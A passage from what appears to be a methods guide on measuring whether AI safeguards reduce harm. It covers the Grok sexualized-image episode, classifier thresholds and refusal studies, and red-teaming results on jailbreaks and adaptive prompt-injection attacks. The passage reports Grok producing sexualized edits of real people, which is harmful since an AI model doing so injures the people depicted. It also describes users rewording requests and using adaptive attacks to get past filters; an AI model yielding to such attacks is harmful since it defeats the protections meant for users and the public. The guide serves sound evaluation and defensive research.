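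They then repeated the analysis on 19 false dates from January 2024 to January 2025. The p-value was 0.20, because three of the 19 false dates produced a gap at least as large as the real date did. In all three, comments were above the forecast instead of below it. A test that counted only falls would have given 0.05, the lowest p-value possible with 19 false dates. But errors of more than 60% in either direction show that this series is hard to forecast three months ahead, and the published interval did not reflect that difficulty.

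An easier check had not revealed the problem. When Lin and colleagues fitted the model to 60 days and forecast the next 30, the real comment figures fell inside the 90% interval 92% of the time. A forecast that is reliable for one month can evidently be poor over three, so the false-date test should cover as long a period as the real one.

The number of corrections passed the same test. It was 139.5% above the forecast, a larger gap than at any false date, and it jumped as soon as the payments began. But the false dates were only 21 days apart, and each used 180 days of data. The whole period holds only about three such windows that don't overlap, so Lin and colleagues treat the p-values as rough rankings.

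False launch dates can be evenly spaced if the timing of the real launch had nothing to do with the harm, but they should fall on spikes in harm if the safeguard launched at one.

### Check an outcome the safeguard couldn't affect

As in a staggered rollout, a fall in harms that the safeguard doesn't target points to another cause. The analyst can use the size of that fall to correct the estimate. Suppose a filter for sexual images launches and the harm it targets falls from 20 to 10 per 100,000, while fraud, which the filter ignores, falls from 10 to 8. If something else reduced both by 20%, the targeted harm would have fallen to 16 without the filter, so the filter prevented 6 per 100,000 rather than 10.

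The comparison outcome has to respond to the same news, users and model updates as the targeted harm. If it has different causes, its staying flat is weak evidence that the safeguard worked. Like the extra group in a triple difference, it also has to be unaffected by the safeguard. For example, fraud is a poor comparison outcome for a filter that drives people off the product, because their leaving reduces fraud too.

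Neither check helps much if another change arrived on the same day and affected only the targeted harm. The company's log of changes to the model's instructions should therefore also cover model updates, price changes, outages, new laws and news stories. It should record when each change reached users as well as when the company announced it.

### Grok's image restrictions

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Users can publicly ask it to edit a photo, and it posts the result. Through December 2025 they increasingly asked it to undress people. On December 31 Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December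 31 to January 8, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women.

X then limited image generation on its site to paying users. AFP's *Musk's Grok under fire over sexualized images despite new limits* (2026) puts the announcement late on Thursday, January 8, which is why some sources date it January 9. Conger and colleagues report that the limit significantly reduced the number of images. An immediate drop is easy to credit to the limit, because most users had lost access. How many images it prevented over the next nine days is a different matter, and depends on what the surge would have done:

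| Without the limit | Images in the next nine days |
|---|---|
| The fad ends and use returns to its earlier level | 0.3 million |
| Use stays at the level of the surge | 4.4 million |
| Use grows by the same number again | 8.5 million |
| Use grows by the same factor again | 62 million |

We can't tell which row is right from two nine-day totals, and the highest figure is about 200 times the lowest. Daily counts would help a little, but the fad began with one man's posts, so there is no useful earlier trend to extend.

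Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that X announced a wider block on January 14. The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users, and X would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

The best evidence on what the images showed comes from AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. For *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), it collected 20,000 of the account's images from December 25 to January 1, without filtering by content, and used an AI model to label them. People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, appeared in 53% of the images. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share was below 10% by January 13 and 14.

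Sampling error can't explain a fall that large, so the account's output almost certainly changed. The dates make it much harder to say why.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 25 to January 1 | First sample, 53% in minimal attire |
| December 31 | Musk's posts, start of the surge |
| January 2 and 3 | France opens an investigation, and Musk warns users who make illegal images |
| January 6 | X already appears to limit some prompts |
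| January 8 to 9 | Limit to paying users |
| January 10 to 12 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok, and Britain's regulator opens an investigation |
| January 13 and 14 | Second sample, under 10% |
| January 14 | X announces the wider block |

The second sample ended on the day of the announcement, so most of the fall had probably happened already, possibly because X had switched the block on earlier. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) reported on the afternoon of January 14, in *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests*, that Grok had stopped answering such requests from both free and paying users. An interrupted time series that used January 14 as the launch date would have put much of the block's effect into the "before" period. The entry for January 6 comes from *Follow-Up* (2026), an analysis by the software vendor Copyleaks.

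The limit to paying users could also explain the drop, because it changed who was asking. Verified users, who pay for X, made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them after it. Suppose that only 10% of verified users' images in December showed people in minimal attire. Free users' share must then have been about 65% to give 53% overall, and removing free users would by itself have brought the overall share down to 10%. That is a large gap, and one woman whose photos users had altered told Fortune that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). AI Forensics could test this explanation by publishing the December share for verified users.

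Investigations, Musk's warning and boredom may also have changed what people asked for. The number of text questions to Grok on X would be a useful unaffected outcome, since the limit didn't cover them. If text questions fell as sharply as image requests in mid-January, fading attention would be a likely cause of both declines. Images of other subjects wouldn't work as a check, because the limit cut those too. X could isolate the block's effect by replaying paying users' December requests with the block on and off.

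### What happened off X, and later

The fall on X doesn't show that Grok as a whole produced less of this material. When the limit began, the separate Grok app still made images for users without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). AI Forensics found far more explicit images made outside X, including full nudity and sexual acts. In the 2,000 Grok conversations it analyzed, the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Without an earlier sample from the same source, nobody can tell whether users had moved there from X or had been there all along.

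Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with clothed photos of themselves and each other, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) from January 14 to 16, and for 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27 and 28. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts. The test shows that Grok's safeguards were weaker than its rivals', but it used too few prompts to show whether Grok's improved in those two weeks. The true change in the share of prompts that produced sexualized images could be anything from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 32.

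The best later measurement of the X account is in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, by Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026). They sampled public conversations from February 19 to March 27 and analyzed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of the flagged conversations a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. That is 3.05% of the 50,041, or 2.94% without requests from users who presented themselves as the person in the photo.

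The 53%, 10% and 3% figures can't be read as one falling series because the measures differ. AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal attire, including people who may have consented. Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, so the same set of images could give 10% by one definition and 3% by the other. They couldn't retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations. If all of those were abusive, their rate would be 5.8%. They have no comparable data from before the restrictions and conclude that they can't tell whether abuse rose, fell or stayed the same.

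Their data do show that the block was incomplete. Showing this doesn't require an estimate of what would have happened without the block, because X had announced that the account wouldn't make such edits for anyone. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a change into swimwear, while 54.1% involved some sexualized outfit. That would fit a block that works best on bikinis, the example X named. In January, Conger and colleagues had already noticed that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

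Anyone who extends this series should also count the users responsible for the cases. Nine accounts produced 20% of the confirmed cases, so the series could fall because a few users were banned, or rise because a few returned, even if the filter hadn't changed.

The next test of this kind is the European Union's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, as Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Researchers could build a synthetic control from countries outside the EU, unless companies withdraw the tools everywhere. They could also repeat Fontana and colleagues' measurement of the public Grok account, using the same definition, but that baseline was already more than eight months old when the ban began.

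## Use classifier thresholds and model randomness as natural experiments

Even a safeguard that covers every user doesn't treat every request alike. A classifier may block a request that scores 0.81 and allow one that scores 0.79, and a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in the next. An analyst can use either difference as a natural experiment, without a comparison country. Growth has little effect on the comparison because the blocked and unblocked requests come from the same product over the same period.

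### Compare requests on either side of a threshold

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks those at 0.80 or above. Requests that score 0.95 differ from those that score 0.40 in many ways, but requests at 0.801 and 0.799 should be nearly alike. If users' later behavior jumps at 0.80, the block is the likely cause. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity:

effect at the threshold = average outcome just above − average outcome just below

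Other safeguards may block some requests below the threshold, and exemptions may let some through above it. In this "fuzzy" case, the analyst divides by the jump in blocking:

effect of a block = jump in the outcome / jump in the share of requests blocked

Suppose the share of requests blocked jumps from 10% to 90% at the threshold, while the share of users who send another flagged request within four weeks falls from 30% to 26%. A block then makes users 5 percentage points less likely to send another flagged request in that time (4 / 0.8). This estimate applies only to requests that the company blocked because they crossed the threshold.

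Few requests score almost exactly 0.80, so the analyst has to include requests within some distance on either side, called the bandwidth. Suppose repeat attempts rise by 1 point for every 0.01 of score. With a bandwidth of 0.05, the average scores on the two sides are 0.775 and 0.825. The slope alone adds 5 points, which turns the fall of 4 into an apparent rise of 1.

Analysts usually fit a straight line to the outcomes on each side of the threshold, often giving the most weight to the requests nearest it, and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold. They also have to choose a bandwidth, the range of scores to include around the threshold. A wide bandwidth risks including scores where the true relationship curves away from the line, while a narrow one leaves too few requests to estimate the gap reliably.

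Fitting lines also makes the estimate less precise. With evenly spread scores and equal weights, it takes four times as many cases as comparing two averages to reach the same precision. To detect the fall from 30% to 26% with 80% power, a randomized test would need about 2,000 users per group, while this design would need about 7,900 on each side of the threshold, all within the bandwidth. The company also has to store the scores, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that this can require extra data collection.

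### Users who probe and thresholds that move

According to *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021), the most important threat to the design is that people may be able to control their scores precisely. Chatbot users can't see their scores, but they can see when a request is blocked and reword it until it passes. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) suggests that people who saw a community's rules while writing a post may similarly have changed it slightly to get past an automated moderator.

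Suppose a classifier blocks requests that score above a threshold, and 1,000 users fall on each side of it. On each side, 200 users are persistent. Of these, 80% will try again later, as will 20% of the other 800. If the block does nothing, 32% of users on each side will try again. Now suppose the persistent users above the threshold reword their requests until they pass, and the analyst uses the final wording. Those 200 users are then counted below the threshold, so the repeat rate becomes 40% below it and 20% above it, and a useless block seems to halve repeat attempts.

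Analysts could detect this from the request counts, which would be 1,200 below the threshold and 800 above. They routinely test for such a pile-up, but Cattaneo and Titiunik warn that finding none doesn't prove the design is valid.

It is safer to use the score of each user's first scored request than the highest score in a conversation, because a block can change what the user writes next. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows how badly the highest score can mislead, using a model of hospital alerts in which an alert changes a patient's care and therefore their later scores. If some scores rise and others fall, the number of patients can stay smooth across the alert threshold even though the patients on the two sides differ. In one example, an alert that lowers risk by 4 points appears to raise it by 1. In the model, using the first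 score with the fuzzy regression discontinuity formula recovers the true effect, provided early and late alerts work equally well.

Companies also move their thresholds. If the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.70 in March, the analyst should measure each request's distance from the threshold in force at the time. Comparing requests that scored 0.75 in February with requests that scored 0.75 in March would be another before-and-after comparison. A retrained classifier may score the same request differently, so each version needs its own analysis.

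Scores can also change over time. X publishes a Community Note, a user-written correction to a post, when its helpfulness score passes 0.4, but the score keeps changing as people rate the note. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, had only enough computing power to reconstruct the final scores, and some unpublished notes had final scores above 0.4. They could not establish whether getting a first note published makes people write more notes. A company can avoid having to reconstruct scores by logging each one when it acts on it.

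Cattaneo and Titiunik describe further checks. The analyst can look for jumps at scores where nothing happens, such as 0.75, or in what users did before the request, which the block can't have changed. They can also try other bandwidths, or leave out the requests closest to the threshold, where probing is most likely to matter.

### Automated moderation on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) is the best study for an AI company to copy. It covers 412 million Facebook comments that US adults wrote in English between June and August 2022, which a classifier scored for violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if its score passed one threshold, and deleted it and warned the author if the score passed a higher one. The design was fuzzy because Facebook could also delete lower-scoring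 comments after user reports, and other systems could exempt higher-scoring ones.

For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold. They counted the user's later comments and how many of those Facebook hid or deleted. The table shows the effect of a deletion on users with no recent violations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Per user | Average just below the threshold, 7 days | Effect over 7 days | Effect over 28 days |
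|---|---|---|---|
| Later comments hidden or deleted | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |
| All later posts and comments | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −2.0 (−10.1 to +6.1) |

Deletion roughly halved violations over the following week, but it also cut posting by about a third, so violations per comment fell by only about a quarter. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people soon went back to posting as much as before but continued to break fewer rules. The evidence for fewer violations is strong, but the return to normal posting is less certain because the interval around the 28-day estimate is wide enough to include the full drop seen at 7 days.

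Deletion also changed how other people behaved. Among threads with up to 20 earlier comments, those just below the threshold averaged 1.5 later violations, and deletion reduced that number by about 0.9. The reduction was nearly as large without counting the original author's comments. There was no clear effect in longer threads.

The study passed the main checks. Comments did not bunch at either threshold, users' earlier behavior did not jump there, and the results changed little with other bandwidths. But comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden, so the study compares deletion and a warning with hiding, rather than with doing nothing. It also counts only violations that Facebook caught, so someone who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have improved.

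Hiding comments had no clear effect on later behavior. This might be because comments at the threshold were only borderline, but randomized trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, make that explanation less likely. In the second of two trials with 100,000 users each, Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, tested a filter that hid everything scoring at least 0.70 for toxicity, including the worst content. Users with the filter saw 95% fewer offensive posts, but they didn't visit more often or post differently. However, this trial studied people who would have seen the offensive content, while the Facebook study followed the people who wrote it. Seeing fewer offensive posts is also a benefit in itself, which a study of later behavior alone would miss.

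### Compare a model's refusals with its own answers

A classifier normally gives the same request the same score every time, but a language model chooses its words partly at random. *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026) uses this randomness to measure whether refusals make people stop talking to a chatbot. For example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo began with the same request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotizes her cousin. The model refused nine times and answered once.

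Kireyev studied 15 models in two public collections of chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. An AI grader labeled each conversation's first reply as a refusal or an answer. Another model turned each opening prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. Kireyev kept only the prompts that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky, then recorded whether the user sent another message after the first reply.

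The most direct comparison pairs each refused prompt with a near-identical one that the same model answered. The main estimate uses all the conversations instead. It predicts from each refused prompt how likely the user would have been to continue after an answer:

effect of refusals = share of refused users who continued − average predicted chance that they would have continued after an answer

In one of the nine refusals above, the predicted chance was 29% and the user left, so that conversation counts as −29 points in the average. The method then uses the answered conversations to correct errors in the predictions.

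Some models appear in more than one set of conversations, so there are 19 cases, and 13 of them had enough data for a precise estimate. In the table, "risky" means a WildChat sample containing only prompts with some risk.

| Model | Conversations | Change in chance of another message, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
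| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
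| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, no chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Refusals lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 points in seven of the 13 cases and had no distinguishable effect in the other six. Only some of those six results are evidence that refusals had no effect. The interval for GPT-4.1 mini excludes changes of one point or more, but the interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo includes a large effect in one direction and a moderate one in the other. The GPT-3.5 Turbo interval is wide because many conversations came from the same users. If Kireyev had treated those conversations as independent, the interval would have been 6.0 to 10.3 points, and refusals would have appeared to raise the chance of another message.

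Adjusting for the prompt can greatly change the estimated effect of a refusal. With Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to 3 points after the adjustment, so most of it came from the kinds of prompts the model refused.

The models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may refuse differently. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 480 people, found that giving general information without usable details more than halved negative reactions compared with a flat refusal. RAW can't separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of its wording.

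### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

RAW assumes that, among prompts with the same content and risk score, nothing that affects whether the model refuses also affects whether the user continues. The model's random word choice satisfies this assumption. A jailbreak phrase, meant to get around the model's safety training, would violate the assumption if the embedding missed the phrase and people who use such phrases are unusually persistent.

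Timing could also violate this assumption, because matched conversations can be months apart. In one sample, GPT-4 Turbo's refusal rate rose from 8% in November 2023 to 25% in March 2024. Adjusting for the date changed the estimates in the three largest samples by at most 0.13 points, but Kireyev couldn't run this check on the LMSYS data, which have no dates.

Kireyev used Paul Rosenbaum's test to see how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. Suppose that in 100 matched pairs only one of the two users continued, and in 70 of those pairs the user who continued was the one who got an answer. If refusals were random within each pair and had no effect on whether users continued, we would expect about 50. The test assumes a hidden factor that multiplies the odds of a refusal by Γ (gamma) and also makes users leave, and finds the smallest Γ at which the result is no longer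 statistically significant. Here Γ is about 1.6, so the factor would be strong enough if the user who had it was the one refused in about 62% of pairs.

Kireyev treats a Γ of 3 or more as strong, and six of the 13 cases reached it. But three of the six did so only when Kireyev matched prompts on their risk scores alone, which can pair a request for code to destroy the world with a medical exam question. A high Γ can't make up for poor matching. For GPT-4o mini on general traffic, matching on risk scores alone gave an effect of −13 points with a Γ of 4.9, but the main estimate, which also accounts for the prompt's content, was −1. Only three of the seven significant effects reached a Γ of 3 with near-identical prompts: those for the March 2023 GPT-4, the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on general traffic.

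Even a correct estimate can be misread, because users who leave a conversation may not have left the product. Some people abandon a refused conversation and paste the same prompt into a new one, and RAW counts them as having left. In the three largest samples, 77% to 84% of the near-identical pairs came from the same internet address. Users who stay aren't necessarily satisfied either. Among those who wrote something after a refusal, 58% repeated or reworded the request and 20% tried jailbreak tactics, compared with 6.5% who did so after an answer.

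An operator can therefore use RAW to estimate one downside of refusals for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. RAW doesn't measure how much harm refusals prevent, because someone who leaves after a refusal may have given up a harmful plan, taken it elsewhere or had a harmless question.

### Requests that are not borderline

Both designs need requests that could have been either blocked or answered. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, often so predictably that there were too few comparable answers, and Kireyev had to leave it out of the main results. Similarly, a regression discontinuity at a threshold of 0.80 gives little evidence about a request that scores 0.99. The most dangerous requests are often the ones a good safeguard almost always blocks, so these methods reveal least about them. The estimates also average over everyone near the borderline, and most of those users are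 probably not determined attackers who will try dozens of wordings.

The estimate is most useful for small changes to the threshold. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) interprets it as the effect of a marginal change in policy, such as moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.79. It is less useful for predicting the effect of removing the safeguard altogether, which could also change the behavior of people whose scores never come near the threshold.

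*Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (Imai, Nishida and Okamoto, 2026) analyzes a school experiment in Malawi in which students who scored in the top 15% on an exam won about $10. Comparing students just above and just below the cutoff suggested that winning the money improved later test scores. But the experiment also had a randomly chosen group that was offered no prize. Using that group, the paper estimates that the offer itself lowered scores by more than twice as much as winning raised them, possibly because it discouraged students who thought they had no chance. The comparison at the cutoff couldn't detect this because students on both sides had the same offer.

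With an AI classifier, the hidden effect could be in the opposite direction. If knowing that the product blocks certain requests deters people from trying them, the comparison at the threshold misses that deterrence, and removing the classifier would do more harm than the estimate suggests.

A company can learn about a wider range of scores by assigning treatment at random near the threshold and following the usual rule elsewhere, which Cattaneo and Titiunik call a tie-breaker design. For example, it could keep blocking every request that scores 0.80 or above and also block a random half of those between 0.70 and 0.80. This would measure the effect of a stricter threshold across that range without fitted lines, but it would cause some extra false refusals during the test.

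## Track attackers who adapt or go elsewhere

Harm from determined attackers usually drops when a safeguard launches, rises again as they learn to get around it, and drops again when the company updates it. Some attackers switch to another product instead. An analyst who looks only at one product in the first week after launch will miss both reactions.

### Protection wears off

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it had trained on examples generated from written rules about what to block. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, nobody succeeded in the first five days, so a five-day test would have missed the four participants who succeeded on the sixth and seventh.

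Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the demo shows how one fixed safeguard held up under sustained attack. It doesn't show how fast protection would wear off in normal use. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which real attackers would have to work out for themselves. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have made participants try harder. In normal use, Anthropic could have fixed weaknesses as people found them.

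Suppose the pass-through rate rises steadily after each update, and every update brings it back to where it started. Then:

average pass-through rate = rate just after an update + weekly rise × weeks between updates / 2

If the share of attempts that succeed starts at 5%, rises by 2.5 percentage points a week and returns to 5% with an update every 12 weeks, it averages 20%. If half would succeed without the safeguard, a test at launch suggests that it prevents 45 successes per 100 attempts, but over the whole cycle it prevents only 30. Halving the starting rate would lower the average to 17.5%, while updating twice as often would lower it to 12.5%. A regulator should therefore ask how quickly a company repairs its safeguards, as well as how strong they were at launch.

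Claude Fable 5 went through part of this cycle in three weeks. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, and by June 12 the US government had learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass and imposed export controls. Anthropic suspended the model and brought it back on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier succeeds over 99% of the time against the technique that prompted the update, but this is little evidence of how well it will work against the next technique.

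### Fixed tests flatter a defense

A test set collected before launch contains only attacks that were already known, and the developers may have trained the safeguard on similar ones. In an adaptive test, the attacker watches how the defense responds and revises the attack. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defenses this way, with success rates above 90% for most of them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites this result alongside an earlier study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defenses tested.

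Four papers from 2026 found the same gap, mainly for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file for an AI agent to follow. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tested defenses for agents that browse the web, including SnapGuard. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* took the most successful attack on each of several defenses and averaged the results. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* compared two ways of training a model to resist attacks, BCT and ACT. *Composable Trust for Language Models* tested a defense with several layers.

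| Defense | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, on one web agent | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| Average of several defenses, on a small Qwen model | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| BCT, on GPT-OSS-20B | 4.4% | 57.4% |
| ACT, on GPT-OSS-20B | 29.6% | 37.0% |
| Layered defense | 6% | 13% |

BCT does far better than ACT against fixed attacks but worse against adaptive ones. A company that chose between them using a fixed test would have picked the weaker defense. The gap between fixed and adaptive results also tends to be widest for defenses that look strong on fixed attacks. Most of the other web-agent defenses already failed against at least 87% of fixed attacks, so adaptive attacks could not raise their failure rates much further.

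The layered defense lost much less. Some adaptive attacks changed what the model wrote, but all 12 attempts to make the system authorize an action failed. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that lasting defenses tend to rely on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. If so, a safeguard that recognizes suspicious wording should lose effectiveness faster than one that limits what an agent may do.

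Since the October 2025 paper, the strongest models have become much better at resisting old attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. Both models would now get nearly perfect scores on a test of old disguises.

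Analysts should keep testing old attacks when they add new ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that its adaptive search sometimes did worse than the fixed attacks it started from. On the stronger defenses, this happened because the researchers didn't let the search return a starting attack unchanged. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked. If old attacks succeed on 20 of 100 test cases and new ones succeed on 30, with 10 cases in common, the analyst should report 40 successes, counting each shared case once.

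### Repeat the test at a fixed budget

A company can estimate how a safeguard's protection changes by having skilled testers attack the live system every few months. The testers' hours, pay, computing budget, level of access and definition of success should stay the same each time. In every round, they write new attacks, starting from whatever has become public by then, and rerun the old ones to check that earlier fixes still work. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes both steps, with old attacks as regression tests and new rounds of automated attacks to check the improvements.

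The result is easiest to use as a cost:

hours per success = all hours spent, including on failures / number of successes

Suppose five testers have up to 40 hours each. Three succeed after 10, 20 and 30 hours, and two run out of time. Averaging only the successful testers' times gives 20 hours, but dividing all five testers' total time (140 hours) by the three successes gives about 47. Leaving out the failures makes a strong safeguard look weak, and it can hide an improvement because the hardest attacks drop out of the average.

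This invented series has a budget of 400 hours per round.

| Round | Old attacks that succeed | New successful attacks | Hours per success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 5% | 2 | 200 | 55 to 1,650 |
| Eight weeks later | 5% | 8 | 50 | 25 to 116 |
| After an update | 1% | 3 | 133 | 46 to 646 |

Results from the old attacks don't change in the first eight weeks, while the cost of finding a new one falls by three quarters. But the numbers of successes, 2 and 8, are so small that a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time even if the safeguard were no weaker than at launch. If the budget and the successes were both doubled, that probability would be about 1%.

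Testers and their tools also improve. Suppose a successful attack takes testers 50 hours in January and 50 hours in December, although the company has updated its safeguards all year. The updates may have done nothing, or they may have only offset improvements in the attacks. To find out, the company can have December's testers attack January's system too. If that takes them 10 hours per success, the updates made the system five times as hard for December's testers to break.

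### Testing Constitutional Classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of Anthropic's classifiers with paid volunteers. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
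|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Reads requests and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Adds a cheap first screen | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Production version, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

In about 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the production version that drew answers to all eight questions at that level of detail. This is strong protection against the people who took part, but the comparison with earlier versions is less certain than the falling rates suggest. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of no more than one. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the rewards and questions changed, so the tests were not a fixed-budget series.

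Finding no attack that works on all eight questions doesn't mean that none exists. If such attacks turned up at random, on average once every 580 hours, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. Who does the testing matters even more than how many hours they spend. No volunteer found such an attack on the version with the low-compute first screen, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, a month after the paper, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated technique for breaking the best-defended systems with what it calls universal attacks, which work across many harmful requests.

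The size of the drop in false refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% was an estimated increase in refusals, equal to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and it wasn't statistically significant. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% listed in the table for the last-generation system.

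### Expert hours and dollars

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the best-known figures on how much effort it takes to break safeguards. AISI's experts found a universal attack on one leading system in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. For a system released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new method. Both tests covered biological misuse, which companies defend especially well. AISI has found a universal attack on every system it has tested.

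AISI's later results don't show that this is a trend. In 2026 its testers got past GPT-5.5's safeguards and obtained hacking advice in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six hours can't be compared directly with the earlier seven, which was for biology, because the time needed can vary greatly with the type of harm. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

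The series also has gaps. AISI had no access to Anthropic's September 2026 model before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

When much of the work is automated, money is a useful alternative to hours for measuring an attacker's effort. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attack toolkit against four models and estimated the cost of finding an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. Across every area tested, the estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

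GPT-5.6 Sol looks weaker in AISI's tests than in FAR.AI's. According to Penligent, a security company citing OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal attacks on the model's cybersecurity safeguards in every round before launch, some within hours. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI tested a later version, after OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks. FAR.AI's headline figures also assume a low-effort attacker with a standard toolkit, while AISI's experts could adapt to what they saw. The $14,000 figure is a reasonable estimate of what a casual attacker would have to spend, but a skilled one may need much less.

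The same caution applies to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of cybersecurity attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra doesn't refuse the other 8.5%, which is about a fifth of Sol's 41%.

### Estimate how much harm moves elsewhere

When a safeguard prevents a harmful success on one product, the same person may succeed on another. The net effect is:

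net reduction = reduction on this product × (1 − share that succeed elsewhere × relative severity) + harm also prevented elsewhere

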